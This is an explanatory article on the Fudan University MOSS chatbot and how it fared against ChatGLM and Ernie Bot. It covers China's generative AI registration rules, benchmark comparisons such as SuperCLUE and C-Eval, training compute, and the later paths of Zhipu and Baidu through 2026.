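One view is that the rules held Chinese chatbots back and favoured large firms. Experts cited by Fortune in July 2023 believed that Baidu and Alibaba were waiting for the final text before opening their products. The dates are consistent with this, as Ernie Bot reached the general public 168 days after Baidu presented it in March, and 152 of those days had passed before the Interim Measures took effect. The companies probably spent some of that time improving their models, so regulation cannot explain the whole delay.

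The evidence that large firms benefited is weaker. Baichuan, Zhipu AI and MiniMax were start-ups, while Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei were not among the first eight. Alibaba's position was unclear at the time. Yicai wrote that it had applied for a permit, but TechNode cited a source at its cloud unit who said that it had already completed the filing. TechNode also noted that all eight organisations were based in Beijing or Shanghai. Still, content screening, complaint handling and assessments cost much the same whether a service has a thousand users or a million, which would have been a heavy burden for a small team like Fudan's.

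The other view is that the government eased the rules to help the industry. Duan, Cai and Jin found the final version more tolerant of an immature technology, and Han Kun's marked-up comparison of the two texts shows that the drafters extensively revised the opening articles. The final version also encourages organisations to share computing power and public training data, both of which the Fudan group lacked. Investors seem to have expected a longer wait for approvals. Baidu's shares rose by as much as 4.8% in Hong Kong on the news, and an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies called it "a positive surprise".

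The government relaxed the rules between April and July but kept the approval requirement, which was the harder part for a small group. The MOSS team had opened its trial in February with an announcement, but by September a general chatbot had to pass a national review before it could open to the public.

### Registration in 2026

The register has grown quickly. Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* counts 302 filed services at the end of 2024, 238 of them new that year, so 64 had been filed before 2024. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the 2025 figures, and the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) gives the latest.

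| Date | Filed services, total | Registered apps using a filed model, total | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 | Digital Policy Alert |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 | MLex |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 | Cyberspace Administration of China |

In September and October 2026, the regulator added 133 services, three of which run on mobile phones. Approval has also become faster, at least in Beijing. Officials there said in February 2026 that filing took two months on average and that 216 models had completed it, the most of any Chinese city or province, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

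Preparing an application has become specialised work. *生成式人工智能服务合规备案指南*, a Chinese guide for companies, covers the technical standards, required steps, common mistakes and legal liability for failing to file. A small university group can avoid much of this work by building an app on a model that someone else has filed, but then it is not offering the public its own model.

The duties after launch have grown too. Apps must now display their model's name and its filing or registration number in a prominent place or on their product page. Labelling requirements began with the deep synthesis provisions. These require a conspicuous notice on potentially misleading content and a mark that does not interfere with its use, and they forbid anyone to remove either. In February 2026, the law firm Merits & Tree reported in *人工智能月刊* (2026) that regulators were cracking down on false information spread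 without AI labels. New rules on services that imitate human interaction followed, and Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026) of Han Kun write in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* that these rules largely completed the regulatory system. One of the services filed that autumn imitates human interaction.

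## How MOSS fared against ChatGLM, Ernie Bot and the companies behind them

When MOSS opened to the public in February 2023, the developers of ChatGLM had already spent more than a year on a model eight times its size, and Baidu had been developing its ERNIE language models since 2019. Both teams presented their chatbots in mid-March. MOSS ranked behind ChatGLM in most tests that year, and behind both rivals in the one test that also included Ernie Bot.

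### ChatGLM's head start

ChatGLM came from a laboratory at Tsinghua University working with Zhipu AI, which the university backed. According to *ChatGLM* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2024), the developers began training its base model, GLM-130B, in late 2021, about a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They trained the 130-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens, blanking out stretches of text and having it write the missing words one after another. They finished in July 2022, and that November GLM-130B matched GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, in an outside comparison called HELM.

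When ChatGPT appeared, the Tsinghua team already had its own large Chinese and English model, GLM-130B, while the Fudan group had to adapt an American one. To turn GLM-130B into a chatbot, the team wrote example questions and answers from scratch, with the model's developers doing most of the writing. The Fudan group had OpenAI's models write its examples. Zeng and colleagues later concluded that real human prompts and conversations, rather than text written by models, were vital to the quality of this kind of training, but they gave no measurements to support this. The April version of MOSS partly met this condition, since its training prompts were based on real users' requests.

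In March 2023, the ChatGLM team put its large chatbot, ChatGLM-130B, online and on the same day published the weights of ChatGLM-6B, a smaller model trained on about one trillion tokens. The team had made ChatGLM-6B small to test new training methods quickly and to let people run it on consumer graphics cards. ChatGLM-6B drew far more attention than its developers had expected. Together with the team's other open models, it had more than 10 million downloads from Hugging Face alone in 2023.

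### Baidu's launch of Ernie Bot

Baidu presented Ernie Bot on 16 March with a supposedly live demonstration that it had recorded in advance, and only invited users could try the chatbot. Baidu's shares fell 10% that day. They rose 14% the next day, more than making up the loss, after analysts at Citigroup and Bank of America tried Ernie Bot and gave it good preliminary reviews. Neither movement is strong evidence of the chatbot's quality, because investors were reacting first to a staged presentation and then to a few analysts' first impressions.

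Baidu gave only an outline of Ernie Bot's training, describing much the same steps that OpenAI had used. It did not disclose the model's size or architecture. The figure of 10 billion parameters that some accounts give for Ernie Bot comes from a July 2021 paper about an earlier Baidu model, ERNIE 3.0.

Outsiders also had trouble testing Ernie Bot. Huang, Bai and colleagues left it out of *C-EVAL*, an exam-style test for language models, because they had no authorisation to evaluate it and publish the results. Zeng (2023) left it out of *Measuring Massive Multitask Chinese Understanding*, a similar test, because Baidu had not yet opened a programming interface. MOSS and ChatGLM-6B appear in both tests because anyone could download them.

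### Conversation tests

The most favourable result for MOSS comes from its own developers. Sun and colleagues compared the fine-tuned April version with gpt-3.5-turbo on 1,200 prompts from users of the February trial. MOSS won 26.86% of the comparisons, tied 31.89% and lost 41.25%. It also won about 70% of its comparisons with the February version, and nearly as many with Chinese Alpaca, a 13-billion-parameter adaptation of Meta's LLaMA model. Sun and colleagues do not say who or what judged the answers.

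The SuperCLUE test that Xu and colleagues published in July 2023 covers all three Chinese chatbots. It has 600 open-ended questions in Chinese, spread evenly over ten categories such as knowledge, code and role-playing. Half the questions stand alone, and half are follow-ups that depend on the previous answer. For each question, GPT-4 compared one model's answer with ChatGPT's and picked the better one or declared a tie. The table gives the share of questions on which a model won or tied.

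| Model | Single questions | Follow-up questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | 65.32% | 47.34% | 57.94% |
| Ernie Bot | 57.09% | 41.70% | 50.48% |
| ChatGLM-130B | 51.19% | 30.14% | 42.46% |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 42.33% | 30.67% | 36.50% |
| MOSS | 27.00% | 15.20% | 21.14% |

Ties count in a model's favour, so a model exactly as good as ChatGPT would score more than 50%. Ernie Bot was therefore probably still somewhat weaker than ChatGPT. MOSS was much weaker than both Ernie Bot and ChatGLM-130B. With 600 questions, its 21-point gap to ChatGLM-130B is far too large to be chance.

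By the same count, MOSS scored 58.75% in its developers' test, almost three times its SuperCLUE result against the same kind of opponent. Follow-up questions explain only a small part of the difference, since MOSS reached just 27% on SuperCLUE without them. The choice of questions probably explains more. The Fudan group tested MOSS on requests from its own users after training it on conversations generated from similar requests, whereas SuperCLUE gives rarer kinds of question the same weight as common ones. The two judges may also have differed in how readily they declared a tie. SuperCLUE is better evidence for ranking the chatbots, because outsiders ran it and used the same named judge for all of them.

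MOSS's results by category fit what is known of its training. It won or tied on 32.1% of role-playing questions, one of its best results, and role-playing made up almost a quarter of its training conversations. On knowledge questions, which were not a listed category in its training data, it scored only 11.9%, compared with 39.3% for ChatGLM-130B and 37.5% for Ernie Bot. It also did poorly on code, scoring 15%, although it had started out as a program-writing model. ChatGLM-130B did hardly better, at 17.1%, while Ernie Bot reached 53.2%. Each category has only about 60 questions, so small differences mean little.

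GPT-4 is an imperfect judge, but its ratings correlated at 0.8 with those of human reviewers on a sample of the questions. Users also ranked MOSS low. Xu and colleagues ran a website where visitors talked to two unnamed chatbots at once and chose the better reply, and collected about 9,900 votes. MOSS won or tied 69% of its contests, the lowest of seven models, compared with 83% for ChatGLM-130B and 86% for ChatGLM2-6B. The site did not include Ernie Bot.

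The SuperCLUE test may have been connected to one of MOSS's competitors. Xu and most of the co-authors list CLUE as their affiliation, and ClueAI published *ChatYuan-large-v2*. The similar names suggest a link but do not establish that the same people made both SuperCLUE and ChatYuan. ChatYuan was not among the eleven models compared, so its makers would have gained little from a low score for MOSS.

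### Exam tests

Several groups instead gave the models multiple-choice questions from Chinese school, university and professional exams. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with and without five solved examples in the prompt.

| Test | Questions | Examples in prompt | MOSS | ChatGLM-6B | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-Eval | 13,948 | None | 33.1 | 38.9 | 51.0 |
| C-Eval | 13,948 | Five | 31.1 | 34.5 | 54.4 |
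| MMCU | 11,900 | None | 20.8 | 28.2 | 41.3 |
| M3KE | 20,477 | None | 25.1 | 23.6 | 48.1 |
| M3KE | 20,477 | Five | 26.8 | 17.1 | 48.3 |

ChatGLM-6B leads on C-Eval and Zeng's MMCU test, but MOSS leads on *M3KE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2023).

The M3KE result is weak support for MOSS. Each question has four options, so random guessing would give 25%, and MOSS scored almost exactly that. ChatGLM-6B's 17.1% is well below guessing, which usually means that a model answered in a form the scoring did not accept. Liu and colleagues note that some models added explanations when told to reply with a single letter, so ChatGLM-6B may have lost points for its format as well as for its lack of knowledge.

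C-Eval has a similar problem. The C-Eval paper gives ChatGLM-6B 38.9%, but ChatGLM's developers report 23.7% for the same model. The two teams probably used different prompts or different ways of reading the answers. This 15-point difference is more than twice the gap between MOSS and ChatGLM-6B, so the exams give only moderate support for ranking ChatGLM-6B above MOSS. They are much stronger evidence that both models knew far less than ChatGPT.

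This may also explain how MOSS could tie with or beat ChatGPT on most of its users' requests and still do badly elsewhere. Huang and colleagues argue that models of around 10 billion parameters can look comparable to ChatGPT on simple tasks but fall far behind on harder ones. MOSS's developers acknowledge that its score on MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions in English, was not competitive. MOSS only matched the average human rater, a level they thought was good enough for giving helpful answers.

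### What computing power explains

With the formula applied earlier to MOSS, training ChatGLM-6B took

6 × 6.2 billion × 1 trillion ≈ 3.7 × 10²² operations.

Training ChatGLM-6B took a little over half of the 6.67 × 10²² floating-point operations given for MOSS, including Salesforce's share. GLM-130B took about 3.1 × 10²³, nearly five times as many as MOSS. Computing power could therefore help explain why ChatGLM-130B beat MOSS, but not why ChatGLM-6B did better on two of the three exams.

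The training text is a more likely reason. Only about 100 billion of MOSS's training tokens were Chinese, and more than a quarter of its text was computer code, which is of little use in a Chinese law or history exam. ChatGLM-6B's developers do not give the Chinese share of its trillion tokens, but even a quarter would be two and a half times as much Chinese text as MOSS had. Zeng found that a model with just 560 million parameters outscored MOSS, and concluded that data and training methods matter as well as size. These comparisons do not isolate a single cause, because the models differ in size, text and fine-tuning.

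Counting the operations used to train one finished model also ignores a team's ability to train again. The ChatGLM team released a new 6-billion-parameter generation in June 2023 and another in October, each trained from scratch. The team reported that its C-Eval score rose from 23.7% to 51.7% and then to 69%, although the last figure is for a version without conversational fine-tuning. It also trained models of six sizes, from 1.5 billion to 130 billion parameters, to learn how performance changes with scale. The Fudan group relied on another institution's chips for pre-training and would have needed them repeatedly for a programme like ChatGLM's. This dependence was probably a greater disadvantage than the size of any single training run.

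### The Fudan group after April 2023

Sun and colleagues most likely never released the final, preference-trained version of MOSS-003, since their model card still listed it as forthcoming in 2026, three years after they had promised it. The outside tests, SuperCLUE and M3KE, both used the April version without preference training or tools.

The final model would probably have done better, but not by enough to catch up. In the developers' own comparison, the version with preference-aware training beat the one with supervised fine-tuning alone on about 40% of prompts and tied or lost on the rest. That is a useful improvement, but MOSS had trailed ChatGLM-130B by 21 points on SuperCLUE.

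Other researchers could not properly check even this gain. According to the card, the group had published only a small part of the conversations used to train the April version and had not released the preference model or its data. A journal published the full account of the method in 2024, when the models it described were about a year old.

The group's continued research included the LOMO method. Three of the people behind MOSS also co-wrote *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023), which examines whether a model can recognise the limits of its own knowledge. This is a broader idea of honesty than the one in MOSS's training data.

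### Zhipu and Baidu up to late 2026

Zhipu went on to build much larger models, including GLM-4, which it trained on about ten trillion tokens and introduced in January 2024. By December 2024, its ChatGLM app had more than 25 million users but brought in only a little over 10 million yuan ($1.4 million) a year, according to TechNode's *Former Microsoft and Alibaba veteran Hu Yunhua joins Zhipu AI* (2024).

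Zhipu, now known abroad as Z.ai, has since concentrated on programming. Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Zhipu AI sparks new ‘DeepSeek moment’ with cost-effective coding model* that its GLM-5.2 was the first Chinese model to rank in the global top three on a major benchmark. In September 2026 the company completed a financing of around $5 billion, according to TechNode's *Z.ai completes around US$5 billion financing for next-generation GLM models* (2026). About $2 billion of that came from a share placement (a sale of stock to selected investors).

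Zhipu announced its latest model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November 2026. It is the company's first flagship model to use a Loop Transformer, which passes the text through the same group of layers several times, as 罗 (2026) explains in *智谱发布GLM-5.4，瞄准泛AI编程领域*. This allows more computation without more parameters, and Zhipu rates GLM-5.4 as equal to models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. GLM-5.4 can also interpret images and take in a million tokens at once (TechNode, *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context*, 2026), whereas the April version of MOSS could handle 2,048.

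吕 (2026) reported in *智谱GLM-5.4上线，3万亿参数新模型有望下月推出* that Zhipu's management expects to launch GLM-5.5 in December 2026 with about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as its existing base model. That would be nearly 190 times the size of MOSS.

Baidu found a larger audience sooner. In December 2023, four months after opening Ernie Bot to the public, it announced that the chatbot had passed 100 million users, and it reported 300 million by June 2024. These totals do not show how many people used the chatbot regularly. Baidu began charging 59.90 yuan a month for its best model in November 2023, repositioned the chatbot as a search assistant in September 2024, and made it free again in March 2025.

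Baidu also changed its mind about secrecy and released Ernie 4.5, announced in March 2025, with open weights. Its founder, Robin Li, said that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open models, had shown how much open weights can help a model spread. The Fudan and Tsinghua groups had published their weights two years earlier. Baidu followed with Ernie 5.1 in April 2026 and Ernie 5.5 Flash Base that November. Flash Base has 280 billion parameters but uses 14 billion for each token, slightly fewer than MOSS did.

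### A lost race or a different aim

MOSS failed as a competitor to ChatGPT. It opened more than three weeks before Ernie Bot, but by July it trailed Baidu, the Tsinghua team and the start-up MiniMax on the SuperCLUE benchmark. The promised final model did not appear, while Zhipu and Baidu repeatedly replaced their models. The Fudan group had meant to compete, at least to some extent, since it had likened MOSS to ChatGPT and offered to license it to businesses.

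The group's defenders can point out that it had already ruled out coming close to ChatGPT in its apology after the launch crash. In their 2024 paper, Sun and colleagues wrote that the purpose was to show that such a model was feasible "under resource-limited conditions" and to give universities and companies something to learn from. By that standard, eight students with borrowed chips did well to build a chatbot that tied with or beat ChatGPT on more than half of the requests from MOSS's own users.

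The apology from February 2023 makes this view credible. The 2024 paper alone would be weak evidence for it, because the group wrote the paper already knowing how the competition had turned out. The group achieved the aim only in part. It showed that a small team could build a working chatbot cheaply with the help of OpenAI's models, but withheld much of what others would need to repeat the final stage of training.

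ChatGLM also came from a university laboratory, so MOSS's university origin does not fully explain how it fared. Tsinghua's researchers worked with a company that could pay for successive generations of models, and they had started on a large model before ChatGPT made building one urgent.
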